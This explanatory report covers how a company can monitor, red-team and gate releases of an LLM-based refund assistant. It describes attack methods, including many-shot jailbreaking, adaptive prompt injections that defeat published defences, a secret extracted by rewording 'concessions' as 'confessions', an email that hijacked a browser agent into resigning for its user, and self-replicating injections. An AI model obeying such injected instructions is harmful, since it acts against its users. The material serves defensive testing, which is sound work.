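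These records are often in different places. The retailer's website stores the conversation, the payments team has the refund record, and the model supplier has details of how it ran the model. Rao and colleagues list this fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. With a shared identifier for each conversation, the retailer could at least link its own records, but it would still depend on the supplier for the rest.

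Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring. Besides security, they cover whether the system still works as intended, runs consistently, serves its users well, complies with the rules and benefits people more broadly. For example, a jump in the share of customers who ask for a human may be the first sign that a new model has begun to refuse honest claims, even though no security alert has gone off.

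The retailer also has to be able to act on what it learns. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the inability to restore an earlier version as a vulnerability of a deployed system. NIST has proposed separate work on responding to cyberattacks against AI and on responding to misuse and malfunction. The distinction matters because a security team might know how to block an attacker but not what to do about an assistant that gives dangerous medical advice to a customer who asked in good faith.

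### Why monitoring can't replace earlier tests

Monitoring usually finds a flaw after it has harmed someone. A company can limit the damage by first releasing a new version to a small share of its customers, but this also slows discovery. Suppose a flaw would mislead five customers a day at full release, staff notice one in four such cases, and a repair takes two days. On average, the flaw misleads four customers by the time staff notice it, however many people have access. At full release, this takes less than a day, and the flaw misleads ten more customers during the repair. If only a tenth of customers have the new version, discovery takes eight days, but the flaw misleads only one more customer during the repair. The smaller release reduces the total from 14 to 5, but some customers are still misled because the company relies on them to reveal the flaw.

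Privacy restricts what the retailer can keep and who can read it. Conversations with a shop contain names, addresses and sometimes details of illness or debt. Rao and colleagues report a conflict between detail and privacy, and legal barriers to sharing logs that contain personal data. Privacy also hampered Anthropic's engineers when they investigated Claude's faulty answers in 2025. The retailer could delete the full text after a few weeks and keep only the configuration, tool requests and filter decisions for longer, but it would struggle to investigate a complaint made three months after the conversation.

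Automated detectors also make mistakes, which matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily conversations contain a serious attack. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations will raise about 109 alerts a day, of which only 9 are real. Staff who find that 11 alerts in 12 are false may soon stop reading them carefully.

The retailer also wouldn't know that the detector catches 90% of attacks. Measuring that requires finding the attacks it missed, and Rao and colleagues describe reliable labels for live data as delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. A red team can help by sending its own attacks and counting the alerts, but this measures only how well the detector recognises attacks the red team thought of.

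The retailer also cannot rely on customers to report problems. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so a customer who has just talked the assistant into an undeserved £500 refund is unlikely to report it.

How often to review all this remains unsettled. The workshop participants asked whether events, elapsed time or both should determine when to monitor, which is much the same question as when to red-team. Rao and colleagues record the question but don't propose an interval.

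### Paying outsiders to look

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Companies have long used bounties to find conventional security flaws, and some now use them for the behaviour of AI systems too. OpenAI runs a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. One category covers text that reliably hijacks another user's agent or makes it leak data. The programme rewards reports of design or implementation issues that lead to material harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

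Bounties can also have a narrow target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five biological safety questions without triggering moderation. The offer covered one model in one product, and applications were open from 23 April to 22 June 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

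A bounty brings in people who don't share the developers' assumptions, and the company pays for results instead of time. But the company can't direct the search as it could with a hired team, because outsiders choose what to attack based on the rewards, the prestige or their own skills. If the retailer receives no reports for six months, its assistant may be secure, or nobody may have bothered to attack it. A penetration test that finds nothing at least leaves a record of what the testers tried.

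A bounty would also be difficult for a small retailer to run, because someone must check every report and participants need test accounts so that they don't experiment on real customers' orders. It makes sense to open one only after the company has fixed the flaws that its own tests can find. Otherwise it will pay outsiders to report flaws it could have found by running a stored list of attacks.

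### Which stage suits which flaw?

The retailer should deal with a failure during design if the application's structure can make it impossible. Examples include the voucher loophole and any plan to let a model read strangers' reviews while it has access to the refund tool. Testing during development suits mistakes in ordinary code, such as accepting a negative refund, because a programmer can reproduce them every time, often without calling a model.

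Pre-release testing is well suited to finding failures that arise from the combination of prompt, model, documents and filters, because that combination doesn't exist earlier. Real use is the best source of information about rare failures and purposes that nobody foresaw. Once the retailer knows about the pacemaker question, it can add the question to its threat model and every later pre-release test, so testers can check for the flaw before customers encounter it again.

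The right stage for testing also depends on whether the retailer can undo the harm. If the assistant recommends the wrong jacket size, the customer can send the jacket back, so the retailer can reasonably rely on complaints to find some of these errors. An undeserved refund is harder to recover, but the £500 limit caps each loss. If the assistant gives a customer's home address to a violent former partner, no later fix can undo the harm. The retailer should prevent that in the design and test for it before release, even if its monitoring would detect the leak within seconds.

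## Why does an unchanged application need new attacks?

A new attack can threaten an application that nobody has changed. Anthropic made one such attack, many-shot jailbreaking, public in 2024. As Ofcom describes it, the attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an AI assistant readily answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question at the end. With enough of these fake exchanges, the model becomes more likely to answer. Applications built on models that could read such long inputs were just as vulnerable before the announcement, but few attackers knew to try the attack and few developers had tested for it.

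The configuration *c* stayed the same while the set of known attacks *A* grew, so a schedule based only on configuration changes would not have triggered a test. This is the main limit of the claim that tests should follow changes.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team attacked a video application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing tool. A specially written file could make the application access the company's internal network. Developers can check the versions of such components against published lists of known flaws, but no list could cover every way to get a model to grant a refund.

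### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed test sends the same prompts however the application responds, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the failures and rewrites the attack to get around whatever stopped it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

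In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a batch of attack texts, scored them, and used the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

One of the defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences of this kind, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented its malicious steps as prerequisites for the user's request. Repeating the request didn't help, because the model treated those steps as part of carrying it out. Training a model to resist known attacks did no better, and adaptive attacks raised the success rate against one such defence from 2% to 96%.

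These figures show how many working attacks a fixed test can miss, but not what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence in each decision. They did not try to measure how much effort each defence would require of an attacker. They also compared two kinds of attack on the same defence, not attacks from different years.

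If the retailer replays its 200 stored attacks every night against an unchanged assistant, the success rate should stay the same except for chance. The replay can reveal a silent update to the model and confirms that earlier fixes still work, but it gives no information about other attacks. The earlier estimate of a flaw's lifetime therefore doesn't hold, because it assumed independent runs.

Generating new prompts solves this only if they differ in more than wording. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one version of the model on each collection and attacked both versions with three methods they had not seen. The version trained on PISmith's larger collection did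 worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version.

The test was small, and the researchers had chosen tasks that were already easy to attack, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of their four experiments. They think both tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the model that it had already finished the user's task. The tools' checks for variety measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters. A vendor's claim of thousands of successful attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also counts the techniques behind them.

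### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that a developer can never add enough rules to stop every new prompt attackers might find. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

Vassilev defines guardrails broadly. They include the cleaning of training data, the model's safety training, filters on messages and answers, approval steps and monitoring. For the proof, Vassilev treats them all as a single checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth:

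1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts. If there were a longest forbidden prompt, an attacker could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it and get a longer one.
2. The complexity of a prompt is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. For example, "ha" repeated a million times is long but simple, because a very short program can print it.
3. Choose a large number *n*, such as a million bits. There are only finitely many programs up to that length, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts must therefore have a complexity greater than *n*.
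4. Suppose the checker could verify this for even one prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and then prints that prompt.
5. That program would be short. Only the number *n* has to change from case to case, and writing a million in binary takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits prints a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

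For every checker, there are therefore true statements about forbidden prompts that it can't verify. Vassilev concludes that any finite set of guardrails will miss some prompts. A second version of the theorem covers real models, which limit the length of their inputs. Such a model could in principle be tested on every possible input, but there are far too many. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages.

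The step from blind spots to successful attacks is weaker than the rest of the argument. The checker can't verify how complex a prompt is, but a filter only has to decide whether to block it. A filter that blocks every message would let no attack through, and the theorem would still be true of it. The difficulty is to stop attacks while still answering honest customers, and the formal proof doesn't include that requirement. The proof also doesn't show that a prompt could get a £900 refund past ordinary code that compares every refund with the purchase price.

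The conclusion is more convincing for guardrails that have to judge what language means. Vassilev gives the example of a user who asks how people break the encryption systems used by banks. The question could be historical, academic or a request for help with a crime, and the wording alone may not show which. Separate evidence also supports the idea that model training can't remove every weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work which found that a long enough prompt can elicit any output a model has any chance of producing.

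Even if Vassilev's conclusion is correct, it doesn't determine how often the retailer should test. The theorem applies equally to an assistant that its owner attacks every night and to one that nobody has ever tested. It also doesn't establish how likely an attacker is to find a prompt that works, and its proof contains no method for finding one. The search might take an afternoon, or it might take longer than any attacker could spend.

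### Making attacks too expensive

Vassilev recommends a three-part response, which NIST set out in June 2026. Red teams should constantly search for new attacks, developers should keep updating the guardrails against the attacks red teams find, and organisations should limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

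Suppose each attempt on the retailer's assistant costs an attacker 1p and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The first success then costs £100 on average, so the attacker loses money on it if the refund limit is £50 but can profit if the limit is £500. The attacker can also reuse a prompt that works. Even with the £50 limit, the attack becomes profitable at the third refund unless the retailer notices and blocks it after the second. Better guardrails, lower limits and faster recovery can therefore partly substitute for one another.

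Bullwinkel and colleagues share this goal and recommend "break-fix cycles", in which a team attacks the system, repairs what it finds and attacks again. Microsoft used several such rounds on its Phi-3 language models. Constantly searching for attacks also leads to more repairs, which need testing because they can introduce new risks.

### Are people or programs better at finding new attacks?

If the retailer has to keep searching for new attacks, it would help to know whether to hire people or buy software. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 puzzles on a platform run by their employer, Dreadnode. Many of the puzzles required users to get a model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked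 entirely by hand.

These percentages measure whether each user eventually solved each puzzle, and only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Automation was also rare. Mulla and colleagues report its share as 5.2%, once of users and once of attacks, but the figure matches the share of user-puzzle pairs (347 of about 6,600).

Much of automation's advantage may come from persistence. One automated session failed 613 times to get a chatbot to reveal a database table called "concessions", then succeeded by asking for "confessions" and calling the request valid and safe. A person would probably have given up much sooner. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The first figure must be too high, because 868 automated sessions of that length would contain more attempts than the whole dataset, but the difference was probably still large.

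People with a good idea could also be faster than automation. One user asked the model for a riddle about its secret text, with only the answer written out, and got the secret on the twelfth attempt. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, although users had little reason to automate a puzzle they could solve by hand in a minute.

The comparison doesn't show that automation would have helped the users who worked by hand. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program may have been more skilled or more determined. More than half of the automated pairs also included manual sessions. But Mulla and colleagues suspect that users were more likely to automate the harder puzzles, which would make automation look less effective than it is.

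Puzzles also suit automation better than most red-teaming does. The solver knows there is a secret to find, and a program can easily check the answer. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to attacks on the refund tool, where a program can check whether money has moved, but a poorer guide to whether the assistant gives dangerous advice about pacemakers. A real application might also block an account long before its 614th attempt.

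Nasr and colleagues found the opposite on selected defences and scenarios. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the people in the contest succeeded in all of them. But this compares one program with the combined efforts of a crowd. If each of 500 people independently had a 1% chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The retailer wouldn't match the crowd's success rate by hiring two testers for a fortnight.

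By October 2024, Bullwinkel and colleagues had carried out more than 80 red-teaming operations at Microsoft. There were too many products to test by hand, so they built PyRIT, a tool that generates attacks and scores the answers. They still consider human judgement crucial. They report that a judge model can recognise hate speech reasonably well but is less reliable in fields such as medicine, where they have asked experts to assess the answers. In other exercises, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one. People have to decide what a harmful reply would look like before a program can score such a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues base this advice on experience and don't give success rates for people and programs.

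Automated attackers have improved since these studies. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a summary of the company's results, reports that GPT-Red beat human red-teamers by 84% to 13% in a test of prompt injection. OpenAI still needs people for attacks that use images or unfold over several messages. Other companies also still pay people to find attacks. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

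The best way for the retailer to split testing between programs and people probably depends on whether a program can recognise a successful attack. The retailer could run automated searches against the refund tool and spend its budget for human testers on medical advice, long conversations and finding out what else might go wrong.

### What does a human exercise cost?

Ofcom estimated the work involved in a fictional example. A large social media service, used mainly by children, wants to add a chatbot and tests whether it will produce content that promotes eating disorders. This is the service's first red-teaming exercise, and Ofcom's estimate comes to 143 person-days:

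| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |

The team writes the first prompts by hand, but a language model already expands them into 10,000 variations and classifiers judge the answers. Running the attacks takes only 55 of the 143 days, so even if the attacks ran instantly, 88 days of work would remain. Ofcom left out computing costs, which it expected to be small for most services, and the cost of fixing whatever the team finds.

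Ofcom expects repeat exercises to be cheaper. If each repeat took the retailer half as long as Ofcom's estimate for a first exercise, running one after each of its 56 yearly changes would take about 4,000 person-days, or the full-time work of 18 people. Two repeats a year would take 143 person-days. Tired testers also miss things, and one interviewee told Ofcom that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Most companies therefore can't have people search for new attacks after every change, and must do it on a schedule or after an unusual event.

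### Continuous attacks on live products

Large AI companies have the resources to search for new attacks continuously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The agent reads pages and emails, and it clicks and types for the user, so an attacker can try to take it over with a malicious email.

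OpenAI trained a language model to write such attacks by rewarding it when they succeeded. The model sends a draft attack to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond. It then receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the draft and tries again. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's model has an advantage over real attackers.

OpenAI's automated attacker created an email with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. After the attacker uncovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist them,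 strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the new version to all Atlas users.

Here, discovering an attack led to a product change, the reverse of change-triggered testing. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so its account shows that continuous attacks can find real flaws but not how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

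GPT-Red, a more recent attacker, sends a prompt, reads the response and keeps adjusting, dropping the attacks that fail and developing the ones that work (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) reports that OpenAI used it to strengthen GPT-5.6 but kept the attacker private. After this training, GPT-5.6 failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*. That result is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, and a different attacker might find other weaknesses.

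*GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) gives another reason to keep developing new attacks. OpenAI's latest models do so well on common robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had since found a new danger by producing prompt injections that copy themselves (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents in a simulation copied the malicious instructions into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation, but the retailer would still have a reason to test an unchanged assistant if it can write emails that other companies' agents will read.

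*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic called Anvil, which uses Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards. A retailer can't match these programmes, but it may benefit when its supplier runs one, and it will then have another model update to test.

### Have the attackers improved, or has the application got worse?

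Google runs adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe. Attacking old versions might seem wasteful, but it helps to separate two causes of a bad result. Suppose the retailer keeps a copy of its March assistant and tests it alongside the October one:

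| | March assistant | October assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks known in March | 5% | 4% |
| Attacks known in October | 12% | 9% |

The success rate rose from 5% in the retailer's March report to 9% in its October report because the attacks improved. The October assistant resists both sets of attacks better than the March one does. If the retailer compared only the two reports, it might blame its own changes for the rise. Replaying only the March attacks would show a fall from 5% to 4%, and the retailer would not learn that the attacks had improved.

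The retailer can make this comparison only while the supplier still offers the old model. If the application really hasn't changed, the retailer needs just the March column, where the rise from 5% to 12% shows how quickly its old test result is going out of date. The retailer could use such measurements to decide how often to run a fresh search. If a fresh search every three months barely raises the success rate, it can wait longer, at least until someone publishes a new kind of attack.

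## How does continuous testing handle a model update or a prompt change?

In continuous testing, the team treats every model update or prompt change as a small release. They record what changed, test a copy of the new version, and then release it, block it or ask someone to look more closely. This testing is more urgent than a fresh search for attacks, which can run on its own schedule, because someone has to decide whether customers should get the change.

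Suppose a developer adds "Apologise before discussing a late delivery" to the retailer's system prompt, and the supplier offers a new model version the same week. Both changes go through the same steps, but the new model needs far more testing.

### Recording the configuration and noticing changes

The retailer first needs a record of the full configuration its customers are using. Besides the application's parts, the record should cover the service that runs the model and the model's settings, such as how randomly it picks its next word. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists these settings among the changes that can alter an application's behaviour.

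A hosted model's name may not identify it fully, so Chishti and colleagues store the name together with the time of the test. The retailer should also record the judge model's version, because a new judge can change the attack success rate even if the assistant gives the same answers.

The delivery pipeline will detect the new sentence about late deliveries but may miss an edited policy document, a risk that *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) also points out. To catch such edits, a nightly program can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the text does, for each policy document and start a test if any fingerprint differs from the previous night's. The same program can check tool permissions and refund limits for changes. It can't fingerprint the supplier's model, so silent updates to the model need a different method.

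### Matching the tests to the change

The retailer might divide the work like this:

| Change | What to test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording edit to the system prompt | All stored attacks and a set of honest requests | The delivery pipeline; the developer reads the failures |
| New model version | The same tests on the old and new versions, compared attack by attack; output formats; a fresh automated search for attacks | The pipeline, then the security team |
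| New document source | The stored tests, new attacks planted in the documents, and access permissions | The developers, with a security tester who writes the attacks |
| New tool | The tool's own code, then new attacks with every tool connected | The team that built the tool tests its code; security staff or an outside firm attack the assistant |
| Guardrail change | Attacks and honest requests, sent through the complete application | The pipeline; someone other than the filter's author reviews the results |
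| No change for a month | Daily checks for a silent update, nightly stored attacks, and a fresh search when one is due | The pipeline on a timer; the security team runs the search |

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends a similar split for agents, with automated scans on each deployment and on a schedule, and human red-teaming at intervals that depend on the system's risk. AWS sells a tool for the automated scans, but the advice to keep human testers doesn't depend on that product.

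Even a small wording edit is tested with the full stored suite, since its effects are hard to predict. Running only selected tests makes more sense when the full suite takes hours. CASPER, a method from Muse and colleagues, groups tests so that the application behaves similarly within each group and either mostly passes or mostly fails. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group and compares the application's logs with those from the old version. It then ranks the groups by how much their risk of failure seems to have risen, with the largest increase first.

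Muse and colleagues tried this on software that repairs programming errors. CASPER ranked the affected groups better than random ordering for every dataset and testing budget they tried. They didn't test attacks, though, and an attack that matters may belong to a group that looks unaffected. The retailer can use such a ranking to decide what to run first, but it should still run the rest before releasing a new model.

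When a model update and a prompt change are planned together, continuous testing should check each one separately before combining them. If both are tested only together and an old attack starts to work, the developer won't know which change to undo. Testing the new prompt on the old model, the old prompt on the new model, and then both together takes three runs instead of one, but it shows whether either change is harmful alone or only in combination.

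### Running the tests in a copy

Sauter recommends attacking a staging environment, a private copy of the application that customers can't reach. OWASP AI Exchange adds that the copy's configuration should match the live system's.

A new document source needs a two-step test. The tester first hides an attack instruction in a document, imports the document through the normal process, and confirms that a realistic question retrieves it. The tester then checks whether the model follows the instruction. Without the first step, the tester could mistake an attack that never reached the model for one the model resisted. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends planting attacks in documents that are unlikely to rank first, since the search may return them unexpectedly.

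For a new tool, the tester should send forged requests directly to its code, bypassing the model. If the refund code pays £900 when the limit is £500, the retailer has a serious flaw even if the model has never sent such a request. A limit that exists only in the system prompt would fail this test.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with its own check where possible. For a refund attack, the check could be whether the payment step received a request to refund more than the purchase price. This is more reliable than searching the assistant's answer for the word "refund", because the assistant can say it will give a refund without issuing one, or issue one without mentioning it. A judge model or a person has to assess answers that have no simple check. The tests also need legitimate requests, so that an assistant can't pass by refusing everything.

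Muse and colleagues argue that one failed test is weak evidence of an LLM application's quality, since a better version can still get some old cases wrong, so they look for groups of tests whose results have worsened. This is reasonable for tone or helpfulness, but a single failure can be decisive for a rule that should have no exceptions. If the refund code pays out more than the customer spent in one test of 1,000, the developer has a real error to fix, even if the average has improved.

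### Written requirements and release gates

Someone still has to decide how bad the results must be to stop a release. Chishti and colleagues propose deciding this in advance, using three components. A *production contract* is a written list of required behaviours, each with a measurable threshold. A *risk-category-based regression suite* groups tests by what could go wrong and scores each group separately. A *compatibility gate* compares each group's score with its threshold and blocks the update for review if any group falls short.

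Their example is an assistant that writes code. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, including some mandatory ones. Its structured data must have the correct format every time, and its code must contain no security violations. The retailer could write its own contract in the same way:

| Written requirement | Group of tests | Block the update if |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the purchase price | Refund attacks | Any attack succeeds |
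| Every refund request has the correct format | Ordinary refund claims | Any request has the wrong format |
| Honest customers get the refunds they are due | Ordinary refund claims | Fewer than 95% of claims succeed |

Separate scores prevent a gain in one group from hiding a loss in another. Suppose the new model handles 30 more honest claims correctly but lets two refund attacks through. The total score improves, but the gate blocks the update.

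When a gate blocks an update, Chishti and colleagues suggest adapting the prompt, changing the surrounding process or switching to a fallback, then testing again. The supplier's release notes can't replace the contract, because they describe general improvements and don't cover the retailer's refund rules.

Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts covering login functions, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times. Login and database code stayed stable across the models, but structured output varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Either change could break an application that passes the output straight to another program.

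They also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure, partly because Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. But identical prompts elsewhere in the trial passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could easily explain a single failure.

The trial shows that a small team can write such a contract and sort tests under it, but it provides weaker evidence that the gate catches harmful updates. Chishti and colleagues used Claude's web interface, which didn't show exact model versions or let them control the settings. They collected the answers by hand, chose thresholds by intuition and reported examples instead of pass rates for each group. Most of the comparisons were between models already known to be different, and none of the tests attacked a working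 application. Chishti and colleagues call the trial exploratory and leave open how to choose thresholds, how many runs to make and how to tell whether a test suite covers enough.

### A release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, reports on a gate that a development team used for four weeks. The application was a marketing assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the company's own staff had used it. Whenever developers merged new code into the main version, the pipeline tested the assistant and scored it on five measures:

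| Measure | Needed for release | Rejected outright | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers met | Under 15 seconds | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96–100% |
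| Answers with evidence, where the task required it | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50–100% |

The gate released a version if it met all five thresholds, rejected it if any score fell below 70% of its threshold, and otherwise held it for a person to review. Over more than 20 internal releases, it approved 36 runs, rejected two and held none.

Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only half the answers that needed evidence cited any. The assistant scored 100% for task completion in both, so a gate that relied on that score would have passed both runs. This supports scoring each kind of failure separately.

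Maiorano also removed measures from the gate to see which decisions would change. Without the evidence measure, the gate would have approved both rejected versions. Removing the safety measure changed nothing. Maiorano concludes that evidence was the main sign of severe regressions, but this conclusion is based on two consecutive runs, and the evidence score was the only reason for calling the regressions severe.

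The safety score was identical in all runs with the same number of tests. It was 97.0% in all nine runs with 59 tests, for example, and 96.0% in all eight runs with 106. The score changed only when the team changed the suite, so it didn't register an effect from any release. The most likely explanation is that the same one or two tests failed every time and the 95% threshold allowed those failures. With a similar threshold, the retailer could keep releasing versions in which 10 of its 200 stored attacks still worked. It should therefore list by name the attacks it is willing to tolerate and block the release if any other attack succeeds.

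The gate approved all of the last 36 runs. The releases may all have been good, or the gate may have missed regressions. Without outside customers, Maiorano had no record of harm in normal use to check which was true. The gate never held a version, so the human-review route also went untested.

A separate check of 60 answers suggests that the gate missed some faults. Two people and a judge model assessed the answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The judge rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for problems such as invented product features and text that broke off early. The two people agreed with each other on 83.3% of the answers, but one agreed with the gate on 66.7% and the other on 63.3%. The 63.3% agreement was no better than chance, given how often that person and the gate each approved answers.

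Some of this disagreement was inevitable because 16 of the 20 answers that the gate had failed were too slow, which nobody could tell by reading them. The retailer would need both the gate's checks and a judge of content, since they measured partly different things. It would also need people to read a sample of the answers that passed, since errors in those answers reach customers.

### Releasing to a few customers and going back

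A version that passes can go first to a small share of customers. The retailer should keep each customer on one version for the whole conversation, since staff can't attribute a failure to either model if both handled messages in it. Staff should also compare the two groups over the same days, because a sale or a postal strike could raise complaints in both.

The retailer also needs a quick way to restore the previous version. It should restore the whole tested configuration, not just the part that seems to have failed. If developers rewrote the prompt to suit the new model but restore only the old model, customers get a combination of old model and new prompt that may never have passed a test.

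Rolling back can fail in other ways. The supplier may have retired the old model. A deleted document may remain in the search index or in a stored copy of earlier results, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing that deletion removes it. Restoring the old assistant also doesn't recover refunds that the new one has already paid. The retailer should therefore practise rolling back before it needs to, and keep a separate switch that turns off the refund tool immediately.

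### Adding findings to the suite

Each confirmed failure then becomes a new test. Maiorano's team added cases from staff use, failures at the gate and attacks that developers invented, and the full suite grew from 59 tests to 133. The retailer should store several versions of a successful attack, because a repair may stop only the exact wording that testers used. It should also add a similar honest request. For example, an assistant repaired to reject forged policy documents should still accept a customer's accurate quotation from the real policy.

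As a test suite grows, old and new scores become hard to compare. In Maiorano's study, the share of tasks completed tended to fall as the suite grew, which Maiorano attributes to harder tests rather than a worse assistant. The retailer can check whether this explanation fits by scoring a fixed core of tests separately from the latest additions. If only the score on the additions is low, the assistant probably hasn't got worse.

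### When the supplier changes the model without notice

A release gate can block only the changes the retailer controls. Customers are already using a silent update by the time anyone tests it, so the retailer has to detect the change quickly and limit the damage.

Pinning a version should prevent most such surprises, though not serving faults. But a versioned name doesn't always keep pointing to the same model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It announced the change in its public changelog, but an application that called the old name would have kept running with no change to its code.

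The retailer could check for changes every hour by asking the model a few fixed probe questions, which is much cheaper than rerunning its attack suite. The answers show only whether the model still responds as it did before, not whether it is safe.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes by sending the letter "x" and requesting one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. The method uses the probabilities that some suppliers return for the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, it averages several readings and tests whether the averages have shifted by more than chance would explain. In experiments with small open models, it could often detect a single step of further training.

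Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned these probabilities. A later method, B3IT, needs only the model's answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe how it works:

1. Send the model many very short inputs, three times each, with randomness turned down to the minimum.
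2. Keep the few inputs that produce different first words. On these, the model is almost exactly undecided between two or more words.
3. Ask each of these questions 50 times to record the normal mix of answers.
4. Later, ask five of the questions three times each and compare the answers with that record.

When a prompt leaves a model evenly balanced between possible words, a tiny change to the model can make it always give the same one. Ordinary questions are less useful for detecting small changes, because a strongly preferred answer usually stays the same.

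The two studies measured detection with a score called ROC AUC. A score of 0.9 means that a changed model produces a stronger signal than an unchanged one 90% of the time, while guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks for a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
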